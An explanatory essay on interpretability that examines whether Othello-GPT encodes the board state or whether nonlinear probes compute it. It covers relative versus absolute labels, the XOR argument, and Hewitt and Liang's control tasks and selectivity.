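# Does Othello-GPT represent the board, or does the probe compute it?

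## What is Othello-GPT, and what is a probe of it meant to show?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives its size as 25 million parameters. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves and then searched its internal activations for the board position.

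Language models learn only to continue sequences of symbols. Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT to study a dispute over whether these models rely on a long list of correlations between symbols or build some internal model of the process that produces them. This is very hard to check with ordinary text, because the process is more or less the whole world and nobody can write down its state. In Othello the process is a game, and its state is the contents of 64 squares. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* calls this study and a follow-up perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models contain world models.

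The evidence comes largely from probes. A probe is a much smaller model trained to predict some property, here the state of a square, from Othello-GPT's activations. Accurate predictions suggest that Othello-GPT represents the board, but the probe is trained on examples labelled with the right answers, so it may have learned to compute some of the board state itself.

### The game and the move list

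In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other on an 8×8 board. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must "outflank" at least one opposing disc. This means that an unbroken row of one or more opposing discs, running horizontally, vertically or diagonally, must lie between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover must then flip every outflanked disc, in all directions at once. A player who cannot outflank anything forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

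In the Federation's sample opening, White starts on D4 and E5, and Black starts on E4 and D5. Letters name the columns, and numbers name the rows, counted from the top. Black plays C4, which traps the white disc on D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it black. White answers with C3, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it white again. D4 does not appear in the move list so far, "C4, C3", although its disc has changed colour twice.

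Rows can be much longer than that. A disc placed in a corner can flip six discs along one edge, and the same move may flip more along the other edge and the diagonal. Whether it flips any of them depends on the colour of every disc in the row at that moment, and each of those colours depends on earlier moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that chess is easier to follow from the moves alone, because a player can tell from the move history that a black knight stands on D4, whereas an Othello disc that was black three moves ago may well be white now.

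The list gives only the square of each move, so it also leaves out which player made the move and whether any turns were forfeited. Black usually plays the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, but a single forfeited turn reverses this for the rest of the game.

The list of moves fully determines the board. Anyone who knows the rules can replay the list, notice when a player has no legal move, and arrive at exactly one position. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) relies on this, and Li and colleagues remark that a program to compute the board is straightforward to write. A square is occupied if it is one of the four centre squares or has been played, and Li and colleagues note that a weighted sum over the input moves can determine this. Colour is harder and generally needs more than a weighted sum, because the effect of each move depends on the moves before it.

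### The network

Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. The network has 8 layers, with 8 attention heads in each, and uses vectors of 512 numbers. They trained it to predict each move from the moves before it, without giving it the board or the rules. The vectors for the 60 words started out random, so any information about which squares are neighbours had to come from the games.

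One version of Othello-GPT was trained on about 140,000 games of human championship play, and another on 20 million "synthetic" training games, in which each move was chosen at random from the legal ones. The version trained on synthetic games matters most here, so "Othello-GPT" will mean that version unless otherwise specified.

On games held out from training, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training and 5.17% for the championship version. Garg has since re-tested the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that its prediction was legal at 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. The figure dropped to 98.67% right after a forfeited turn, which is unsurprising because the input doesn't mark passes.

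Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised games, although the number of possible games is far too large for that to be likely. They trained a network on a new set of 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with one of Black's four possible first moves (C5 in their labelling of the squares, which differs from the Federation's). This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

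That rules out the idea that the network looks up stored sequences, but it leaves other explanations open. Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have come up in training through other sequences. They don't regard this as a flaw, because the network receives only moves, never positions. The legality score also counts only the network's first choice, and getting one row of discs right is enough to name a legal move. A network could in principle score very well with a large collection of partial rules and no representation of the whole board, so one has to look at the activations to find out whether the board is represented there.

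### Where to look: the residual stream

In a transformer the obvious place is the residual stream, a term that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For every move in the list, the network keeps one running vector of 512 numbers. The vector begins as the embedding of the move, meaning the learned list of numbers that stands for that word, together with information about its place in the sequence. Each layer then changes it in two steps:

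x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the 8 attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier moves, but not later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that uses only the current vector. Both change the vector only by adding to it. After the last layer, a set of weights turns the vector into 60 scores, one per possible move, and these become the prediction.

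The vector at move 30 is the sum of everything the layers have written to it, and the final step uses only this vector to predict move 31. If the network has computed the board by then, the vector should contain the result. It also contains information about the moves themselves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer "broadcast" which squares players have already used by copying that information into the vectors of later moves.

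They also point out that Othello-GPT has too few layers to compute the board in the obvious way, by updating the position one move at a time. A transformer has no loop in which to do that, so it would need about one layer for each move in the longest game, which has 60 moves. Othello-GPT has 8 layers. If it computes the board, it does so in a less obvious, more parallel way. This is one reason it is hard to settle the matter by asking whether the network "runs the rules".

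### The two probes

To train a probe, a researcher first freezes the network's weights. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) does this with its own Othello networks, as do the other studies. The researcher then feeds in games, records the residual-stream vector x at some layer after each move, and pairs it with the true state of a given square, which an ordinary Othello program supplies. The probe trains on these pairs, and its accuracy is the share of correct answers on pairs it did not train on.

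Li and colleagues tried two kinds. The simpler one is the linear probe:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here W is a grid of 3 × 512 learned weights. Multiplying it by x gives three scores, for empty, black and white, each a weighted sum of the 512 activations. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Each of the 64 squares has its own classifier. Each state of a square therefore has a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the probe predicts the state whose direction x points along most strongly.

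The nonlinear probe puts a step in between:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ forms new weighted sums of the activations, called hidden units. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and W₁ forms the three scores from the result. Without the ReLU, the two grids of weights would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. The ReLU allows a hidden unit to stay at zero until some combination of activations passes a threshold, so the probe can compute a new quantity from the activations before it classifies anything. The nonlinear probe is usually larger too. Each hidden unit adds 515 weights, and the entire linear probe of a square has 1,536, so a nonlinear probe with three hidden units is already larger.

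### What an accurate probe leaves open

Li and colleagues draw the usual inference cautiously, writing that an accurate probe "suggests" that the network's activations encode the feature. Nanda uses an extreme case in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* to explain how this inference can go wrong. If the probe were itself a large and powerful network, it could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from the moves alone. It would be very accurate, and just as accurate on a network that only copied its input forward, because the moves completely determine the board.

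Li and colleagues' probe may read off a board state that Othello-GPT has already computed, or it may finish a computation that the network has only partly done. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the computation the network did. Nobody claims that the probe replayed whole games, and a perceptron with one hidden layer is far from being an Othello simulator.

It helps to keep three claims separate, since the word "represents" tends to cover all of them.

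The weakest claim is that the board is decodable, meaning that some probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. Accuracy on held-out games establishes this directly. The claim is about the network and the probe together, and it can be easy to establish. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives a sceptic's example. A climate model may contain no variable for jet streams, yet a classifier with the right background knowledge could find them in the model's state. Few people would conclude from this that the climate model understands jet streams.

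A stronger claim is that the network has computed the board, meaning that its own layers have derived the colours from the moves and the probe only has to read the result. The extreme probe threatens this claim. Supporting it requires comparing the probe's performance with what the same probe would have achieved if the network had done none of the work.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the board to choose its moves. A network could compute something without using it. Nanda warns that a probe may detect "vestigial features" or a side effect of some more useful computation. Probing alone can't settle this, because a probe, as Nanda and colleagues put it, is "correlational, not causal". Settling it requires changing the activations and observing how the moves respond.

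The claims imply one another in only one direction. If the network uses the board, it must have computed it, since nobody supplied it. If it has computed the board, some probe can decode it, though a particular probe may fail because it is the wrong kind. The reverse inferences, from decodable to computed and from computed to used, each need their own evidence. Garg's survey of the literature lists the standard objections to raw probe accuracy. A flexible probe may learn the task by itself, and even an untrained network can support high accuracy, so decoding the board doesn't show that the network computed it. A network may also ignore decodable information, so decoding the board doesn't show that the network uses it.

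Besides decoding the board from the activations, Li and colleagues edited the activations and found that the network's moves changed to suit the edited board, which bears on whether the network uses this information. The claim that the network represents the board was contentious because the first probe to succeed was nonlinear, and a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself.

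## Why did linear probes fail where nonlinear probes succeeded?

Li and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on the activations after each of Othello-GPT's eight layers. Their best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, while their best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The following year, Nanda and colleagues read the board from the same network with a linear probe that got 0.4% of squares wrong. Their probe was no more powerful than the earlier linear probe. They changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

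### The evidence for a nonlinear representation

Li and colleagues' probes classified each square as black, white or empty, which is called absolute coding. The linear probe's error rate varied little between layers. It was 21.9% after the first layer, 20.4% after the third, its lowest, and 23.1% after the eighth. The nonlinear probe's error rate fell steadily from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth.

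Li and colleagues repeated these measurements with 100 random seeds. The standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between the two probes. The network trained on championship games also showed a gap, though a smaller one, with error rates of about 24% for linear probes and no lower than 9.4% for nonlinear probes.

Their conclusion was reasonable given the evidence. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, and they could change the network's moves by using the nonlinear probe to edit its activations. The network seemed to store the board in a form that it could use but a linear probe couldn't read.

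A nonlinear representation of the board would have been surprising, because many researchers who study the insides of neural networks work from the "linear representation hypothesis". It holds that a network stores each feature as a direction in its activation space, so a weighted sum is enough to read it. One practical reason to expect this is that every attention head and MLP begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so all later layers can directly read a feature that has its own direction. If reading a feature takes a small neural network, each layer that uses the feature has to do that extra computation itself.

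Nanda saw two possible explanations for the 2022 result. The network might store the board nonlinearly and use it in that form. Or it might store simpler features linearly, and the nonlinear probe might compute black and white from them. In that case, the probe would have done some of the computation that Li and colleagues attributed to Othello-GPT.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 study, thought the representation itself was nonlinear. Nanda leaned towards Olah's view but thought the successful edits were moderate evidence for Wattenberg's.

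### How one neuron led to different labels

Nanda found the answer by studying the network's neurons. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last, which made the square C0 an illegal next move. (He counts from zero, so his labels differ from the Federation's.) He then ran the network on the altered game while copying in the activations of individual neurons from the original run. This technique, called activation patching, shows which neurons carry the difference between two inputs. Patching one neuron, number 1393 in what he calls layer 5, restored about 75% of the effect on C0's score.

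To find out what this neuron responds to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and looked at the 30 moves where the neuron was most active. When Black was to move, the neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and when White was to move, it responded to the same squares with the colors reversed.

These two conditions differ in terms of colours, but in terms of players they are the same condition, in which the opponent has a disc on D1 and the player to move has one on E2. C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal, so a disc placed on C0 would then outflank the disc on D1. The neuron also raised the network's score for C0. It seems to detect one of the ways C0 can be a legal move, whichever player is moving.

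Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". As a quick test, he trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves, when Black is to move, and another on even-numbered moves, when White is. He used four million games and left out the first and last five moves of each, which made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' task. Both probes still predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, with almost perfect accuracy.

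He then found that the probe for odd moves also worked fairly well on even moves if he swapped its black and white predictions, though it was less accurate in the corners. The two probes had learned nearly opposite directions. The same direction in the activations meant that a square was black on odd moves and white on even moves. A single linear probe for all moves has to use one direction for black, which will be wrong about half the time.

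Nanda first called the labels "next player" and "previous player", and Olah suggested the simpler "my colour" and "their colour". In this relative coding, each square is mine, theirs or empty from the viewpoint of the player to move.

The Federation's sample opening shows how the two codings differ. The disc on E4 keeps its absolute label, "black", through the first two moves, but its relative label goes from "mine" to "yours" and back to "mine" because the player to move changes. The disc on D4 changes colour twice, and its absolute label changes with it. Its relative label stays "yours" because the disc never belongs to the player about to move.

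Relative coding is much more convenient than absolute coding for predicting legal moves. The rules of Othello treat the players identically, so swapping the colours of all the discs turns Black's legal moves into White's. With relative labels, a single neuron can detect "empty, yours, mine" along a diagonal for both players, whereas absolute labels would require separate checks for Black and White and some way to choose between them. Relative coding changes the label of almost every disc at every turn, but this takes no extra computation because the network doesn't build each position by updating the last one.

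### The same linear probe with two sets of labels

Nanda's experiment was quick and used separate probes for the two players. Nanda and colleagues then trained one linear probe per layer on all moves, using relative labels. They had 3.5 million training games, but the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They tested the probes on 1,000 other games and, for comparison, also reported results for linear and nonlinear probes with absolute labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* repeated the comparison between the two linear probes on a newly trained network of the same design.

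The first three columns of accuracies below come from Nanda and colleagues, and the last from the newly trained network. All figures are percentages of squares.

| Activations | Linear, absolute | Nonlinear, absolute | Linear, relative | Linear, relative (new network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | – |
| After layer 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| After layer 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
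| After layer 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 97.1 |
| After layer 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99 | 98.3 |
| After layer 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| After layer 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| After layer 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| After layer 8 | – | – | – | 99.5 |

With absolute labels, the linear probe never gets above 75% accuracy. With relative labels it reaches 99.6%, better than the nonlinear probe ever does with absolute labels. Both linear results use the same network and type of probe, so the labels must account for the difference.

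The relative probe's 90.9% accuracy on the embedding is almost certainly in the wrong row of the table. The embedding contains only the latest move and its position in the list, which isn't enough to work out 90.9% of the board. Always choosing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%, according to Nanda and colleagues, which is about what the absolute probes achieve on the embedding. The relative column also matches the new network's column almost exactly when shifted down a row. The 90.9% therefore probably describes the activations after the first layer, and each figure below it belongs one layer later. This doesn't affect the main result, but it matters when comparing the relative and nonlinear probes layer by layer.

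The absolute results also differ slightly between studies. Li and colleagues' best linear probe was 79.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for Nanda and colleagues and 75.8% for the newly trained network. It's unclear why. The difference is small compared with the effect of changing the labels, and several later studies have confirmed that effect or the high accuracy of relative probes:

- Garg obtained 74.5% with absolute labels and 98.6% with relative labels, using a linear probe in both cases.
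- Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, reached 99% with relative labels. They also designed a more constrained probe, which learns one vector for each square and one for each of the three states, instead of a separate direction for every combination. It was about as accurate with 57.5% as many weights.
- Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also used this more constrained type of probe to decode the board from Othello-GPT.
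- Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on standard Othello and on variants of it. In one variant a move flips only the two outermost discs in a row, and in another it removes the outflanked discs altogether. Linear probes with relative labels worked for every game, although they were less accurate in early layers and in networks that had learned two games at once.

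A linear readout doesn't require a deep network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that probes on a one-layer network were about as accurate as probes on the first layer of the full network.

Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict the 2022 study, and they are right about the measurements. Linear probes do fail to recover whether a piece is black or white. But that failure doesn't show that the network represents the board nonlinearly, because a representation can be linear for one set of labels and nonlinear for another.

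### Why no weighted sum can tell black from white

A small calculation shows why the choice of labels matters. For a disc on some square, let m be +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black if Black is to move and it belongs to the player to move, or if White is to move and it belongs to the opponent, so it is black exactly when m × s = +1.

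There are four possible cases:

| Disc | To move | m | s | m × s | Colour | m + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black | 2 |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | White | 0 |
| Yours | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | White | 0 |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black | −2 |

Suppose that m and s each have a direction in the activations but their product doesn't. A linear probe can then only compute something of the form

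am + bs + c

where a, b and c are numbers that it learns. Say that it answers "black" when the result is positive and "white" when it is negative. To get the two black cases right, it needs

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these gives 2c > 0, so c must be positive. To get the two white cases right, it needs

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding these gives 2c < 0, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c satisfies all four conditions. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, a standard example of something a linear classifier can't learn.

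Nanda's separate probes avoided the problem because each held s fixed. If Black is always to move, m × s equals m, and if White is, it equals −m. Both are linear, and they point in opposite directions, as he found.

A nonlinear probe can solve the problem with two hidden units. One computes ReLU(m + s) and the other computes ReLU(−m − s). Their sum is the absolute value of m + s, which is 2 in both black cases and 0 in both white cases. Therefore

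|m + s| − 1 = ms

One hidden unit wouldn't be enough. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, so thresholding that output is no better than thresholding a weighted sum.

The same trick works for empty squares. If m is 0 for an empty square, |m + s| is 1, halfway between the values for white and black. Two hidden units are therefore enough, in principle, to distinguish all three states if the probe can also add constants to its scores. Li and colleagues' formula for their probe has no such constants, but two more hidden units could supply one, since |s| is always 1.

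The calculation assumes that the activations have no separate direction for m × s. With 512 activations, a network could in principle store both the relative and the absolute colour of each disc. The absolute linear probe would have found such a direction, so its failure is good evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't store both. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports a different test that supports this. A linear probe was 99.4% accurate, but after its directions for a square were removed from the activations, a new linear probe trained on what was left was only 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three equally likely states. The network seems to keep only one linear copy of the board.

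### Why the linear probe still got 75% of squares right

An accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds because most of it comes from empty squares. An Othello game starts with 60 empty squares, and each move fills one. Othello-GPT receives up to 59 moves, so in a full-length game the number of empty squares falls from 59 after the first move to 1 after the 59th. On average, 30 of the 64 squares (46.9%) are empty.

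Empty squares are also much easier to recognise than colours. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, before its MLP. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on colour, so changing from relative to absolute labels doesn't make it harder to recognise. Lee and colleagues found a similar separation in the vectors their probe learned for the three states. The main direction of variation separated empty from occupied squares, and the next separated the mover's discs from the opponent's.

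If the linear probe recognises every empty square, its accuracy on occupied squares, p, follows from

0.469 + 0.531p = 0.75

This gives p ≈ 0.53, so the probe does little better than chance at telling black from white. This estimate assumes that the probe recognizes empty squares perfectly. If it instead gets 1.1% of squares wrong when deciding whether they are empty, as in Nanda and colleagues' test, p could be as high as 0.55. At 79.6% overall accuracy, Li and colleagues' best linear probe would classify about 61% or 62% of occupied squares correctly, which is clearly better than chance but still poor for a probe meant to find the board.

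Li and colleagues give the error rate of a probe that always guesses "empty" as 52.95% in their main text and 47% in a footnote. Counting the empty squares gives an error rate of 53.1%, so the main text is probably right, and the footnote probably gives the accuracy by mistake.

A weighted sum can get three of the four cases in the table right, so it may seem strange that the probe does so badly on occupied squares. The rule "black if m + s − 1 is positive" fails only when the disc is yours and White is to move. If all four cases were equally common, it would be right on 75% of occupied squares.

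This happens because the probes are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily, rather than to maximise the number of correct answers. If the four cases are equally common, knowing only m or only s doesn't help predict a disc's colour. The cross-entropy is then lowest when a, b and c are all zero, so the probe gives black and white a probability of 50% each for every disc. The rule that gets three cases right has a higher cross-entropy because it gives too much probability to the wrong colour in the fourth.

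In real games the four cases aren't quite equally common, which may explain why the estimate is 53% rather than 50%. Each move adds one disc and flips at least one other, so it shifts the difference between the players' disc counts by at least three in the mover's favour. If neither colour is ahead on average, the player who has just moved must therefore lead by at least 1.5 discs on average, out of an average of 34 on the board. Guessing that every disc belongs to that player would be right at least 52% of the time. A linear probe can do this using s alone, without any information about individual discs.

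Garg's results also support this. With absolute labels, a linear probe got nothing from the network's activations that a record of disc placements, ignoring flips, didn't already provide.

### What did the nonlinear probe compute?

Nanda explains the 2022 result by speculating that the nonlinear probe read off m and s and computed their XOR. He considered taking apart one of Li and colleagues' probes to see how it worked, but thought it would be too much trouble. Nobody appears to have published a direct test since.

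One could probably test this by finding the direction for s in the activations, reversing it, and running the nonlinear probe on the result. If Nanda is right, the nonlinear probe should swap black and white on every occupied square, while a linear probe with relative labels should give the same answers as before.

The explanation requires the activations to contain s. They very likely do, since the residual stream starts with each move's position in the list, which normally determines whose turn it is. Nanda suggested looking for s by subtracting the average position vector for odd moves from the average for even moves, but left this for others to try.

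The attention heads provide some indirect evidence. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, these two types made up more than 99% of the heads in the third and fourth layers. Such heads have to distinguish odd from even moves, and they can do so in a way that a linear probe can't. A head sets the weight of an earlier move by multiplying numbers computed from the current vector by numbers computed from the earlier one. It can therefore multiply the two moves' values of s, and the product shows whether the same player was to move at both points. This would let the network track "my" and "your" moves without computing which player is Black.

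The layer-by-layer accuracies also fit Nanda's explanation. If the nonlinear probe computes black and white from m, it should improve as m becomes easier to read, and it should rarely do better than a linear probe for m. After correcting for the misplaced row in the table, the two probes improve together up to the sixth layer, and the nonlinear probe is between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the relative linear probe after each of the first seven layers. A small deficit is expected if the nonlinear probe has to learn an extra step.

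Garg made perhaps the most useful comparison, by training nonlinear probes with both sets of labels. With absolute labels, the nonlinear probe was 89.2% accurate and the linear probe was 74.5% accurate. With relative labels, the figures were 98.5% and 98.6%. If the network stored the positions of the discs in a nonlinear form, the nonlinear probe should have had an advantage with either set of labels. It had one only with absolute labels, which require the probe to combine m with s.

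Garg's 89.2% is well below the 98.7% that Nanda and colleagues report for a nonlinear probe with absolute labels. This may be because Garg used far less data. The linear probes used only 1,000 games, split between training and testing. A probe with little data would have trouble learning to combine two features that are useless separately, which the relative probes don't have to do.

Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes became more accurate as they added hidden units. This result fits the explanation above less well, because computing m × s needs only two to four hidden units per square. But extra units could help even if the probe was only doing that calculation, because small networks often fail to find the simplest solution to an XOR problem during training, and real activations are noisier than exact values of +1 and −1.

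The other awkward result is that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe fell to 95.4% at the last layer, while relative linear probes remained at about 99.5%. If the nonlinear probe was using m, it must have had trouble with something else, because m was still available. It may be that s becomes harder to read at the end of the network. The final scores depend only on which moves are legal, and the network can compute that from relative labels without information about which player is Black. No one seems to have tested this explanation.

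None of this evidence shows directly what the nonlinear probe's hidden units did, but Nanda's explanation accounts for most of it, while the idea that the board is essentially nonlinear accounts for very little. If he is right, the probe did little more than convert each disc's relative label (mine or yours) into a colour using whose turn it was, which is the same for all 64 squares. It didn't need to work out which discs each move had flipped if the relative labels were already in the activations. A linear probe can still compute something itself by adding up information about individual moves, so its success with relative labels doesn't by itself show that the network fully computed them.

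## What do control tasks and selectivity measure?

To find out how much a probe can do by itself, researchers can train it on labels that the network can't have computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by assigning labels at random, and they called predicting these labels a control task. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They studied English grammar, but researchers have since adapted the method to many other subjects.

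### Why high accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector h = r(x) and loses nothing, so that some function r⁻¹ recovers x from h. Let f be any rule that gives each input a label. Then

f(r⁻¹(h)) = f(x)

If a representation r loses no information about its input, a probe can compute r⁻¹ to recover the input and then apply the labeling function f, which gets every label right whatever f is. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a sufficiently expressive probe, with enough training data, can learn any task from such a representation. Nanda's imagined Othello probe, which replays the game to compute the board, is one example.

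It is useful to know how much a real probe could have learned by itself. Before 2019, researchers often compared a trained network with an untrained one, which shows how much the network's training adds. Hewitt and Liang also wanted to measure how much the probe might be adding.

### How to build a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags. The right tag can depend on context. "Walk" is a verb in "they walk" and a noun in "a long walk". But many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe could do well by memorising each word's usual tag. The activations would then only need to encode which word it is.

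The control task measures how well the probe can memorise such a table:

1. List every distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often, so that each tag was about as frequent as in the real task.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and test it on sentences it hasn't trained on.

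For the phrase "they walk after a long walk", the labels might look like this:

| | they | walk | after | a | long | walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | preposition | determiner | adjective | noun |
| Control tag | adverb | determiner | noun | verb | noun | determiner |

The two occurrences of "walk" have different real tags but the same control tag. Because the draws are independent, no general rule predicts a word's control tag, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. For words missing from its training sentences, the probe can do no better than guessing, which limits control accuracy.

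Each word must keep the same tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing the probe memorised would help with new sentences, and every probe would score at chance. With one tag per word, the probe can memorise the tags and apply them to new sentences, just as it could memorise each word's usual tag in the real task.

The definition of selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

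Hewitt and Liang consider a probe good if it's accurate on the real task and inaccurate on the control task.

### The results for ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. Most of their experiments used the first of its two contextual layers. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text. The nonlinear probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer by default.

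On the real tags, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate. On the random tags, the linear probe was 71.2% accurate and the nonlinear probe was 92.8% accurate, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags, presumably because a small number of common words make up much of any text.

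Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, predicting dependency edges. In a dependency tree, each word except the root has a parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In "they walk", the parent of "they" is "walk". The probe receives the vectors of the whole sentence and picks the parent of a given word. Because the answer is a position in the sentence, the control task couldn't use random tags. Instead, each distinct word was randomly assigned one of three rules for choosing its parent: always the word itself, always the first word in the sentence, or always the last.

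The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It scores each possible parent with a weighted sum of products of the two words' activations. The table gives the main results for both tasks, in percentages and percentage points.

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
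| Tags | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | One hidden layer, with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Edges | One hidden layer, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

(Hewitt and Liang's text gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity with default settings, but according to their own results this is the figure with dropout.)

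With default settings, the nonlinear probe learned the random edges slightly better than the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. Selectivity doesn't measure how much grammatical information ELMo contains, because it depends on how hard the two tasks are. The control task only requires the probe to recognise a word and apply one of three simple rules, while the real task requires it to work out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. A selectivity of 5 for tags therefore isn't comparable with 5 for edges.

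### Making a probe more selective

Dropout was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It randomly sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, which discourages the probe from relying on any one of them. At a typical setting of 40%, dropout slightly reduced the selectivity of nonlinear tagging probes and had little effect on the nonlinear edge probes, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

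Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better for tagging, lowering control accuracy by 12.2 points and real accuracy by only 0.1. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the usual probes were needlessly large. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging but made the edge probes much less accurate on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was more useful for edges.

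Hewitt and Liang chose these settings by hand, using selectivity as a guide, so it isn't surprising that the chosen probes were selective. It is more informative that most of them lost little accuracy on the real task, though the nonlinear edge probe lost 1.8 points. The most accurate edge probes were still nonlinear after tuning, which Hewitt and Liang took as a sign that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. They accept that a nonlinear probe is sometimes the right choice.

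Hewitt and Liang also examined the tagging probes' mistakes. The nonlinear probe was better than the linear one at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that it picked up "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" as separate features and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. If they are right, the probe itself computed the label "plural proper noun" in these cases. This resembles Nanda's explanation of how the nonlinear Othello probe got a disc's colour.

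### What low selectivity does and doesn't show

Low selectivity shows that the probe could have reached a high score by memorising. The probe can learn arbitrary labels for words from these activations almost as well as it learns the real task, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the network has computed anything about grammar. Belinkov (2021) likewise writes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that the accuracy of nonlinear probes "may come from memorization".

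A probe can have low selectivity without having memorised the real tags. A network might store the correct tag of every word in one group of activations and the word's identity in another. A large nonlinear probe could then score 100% when trained on the real tags, by reading the first group, and 95% when trained on random tags, by using the second group to memorise each word's tag. Its selectivity would be only 5 points, although the network represents parts of speech. The two scores come from separately trained probes, so how one learned the random tags doesn't determine how the other learned the real ones.

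For the same reason, selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network. A selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that ELMo contributed 4.5 points and the probe the other 92.8.

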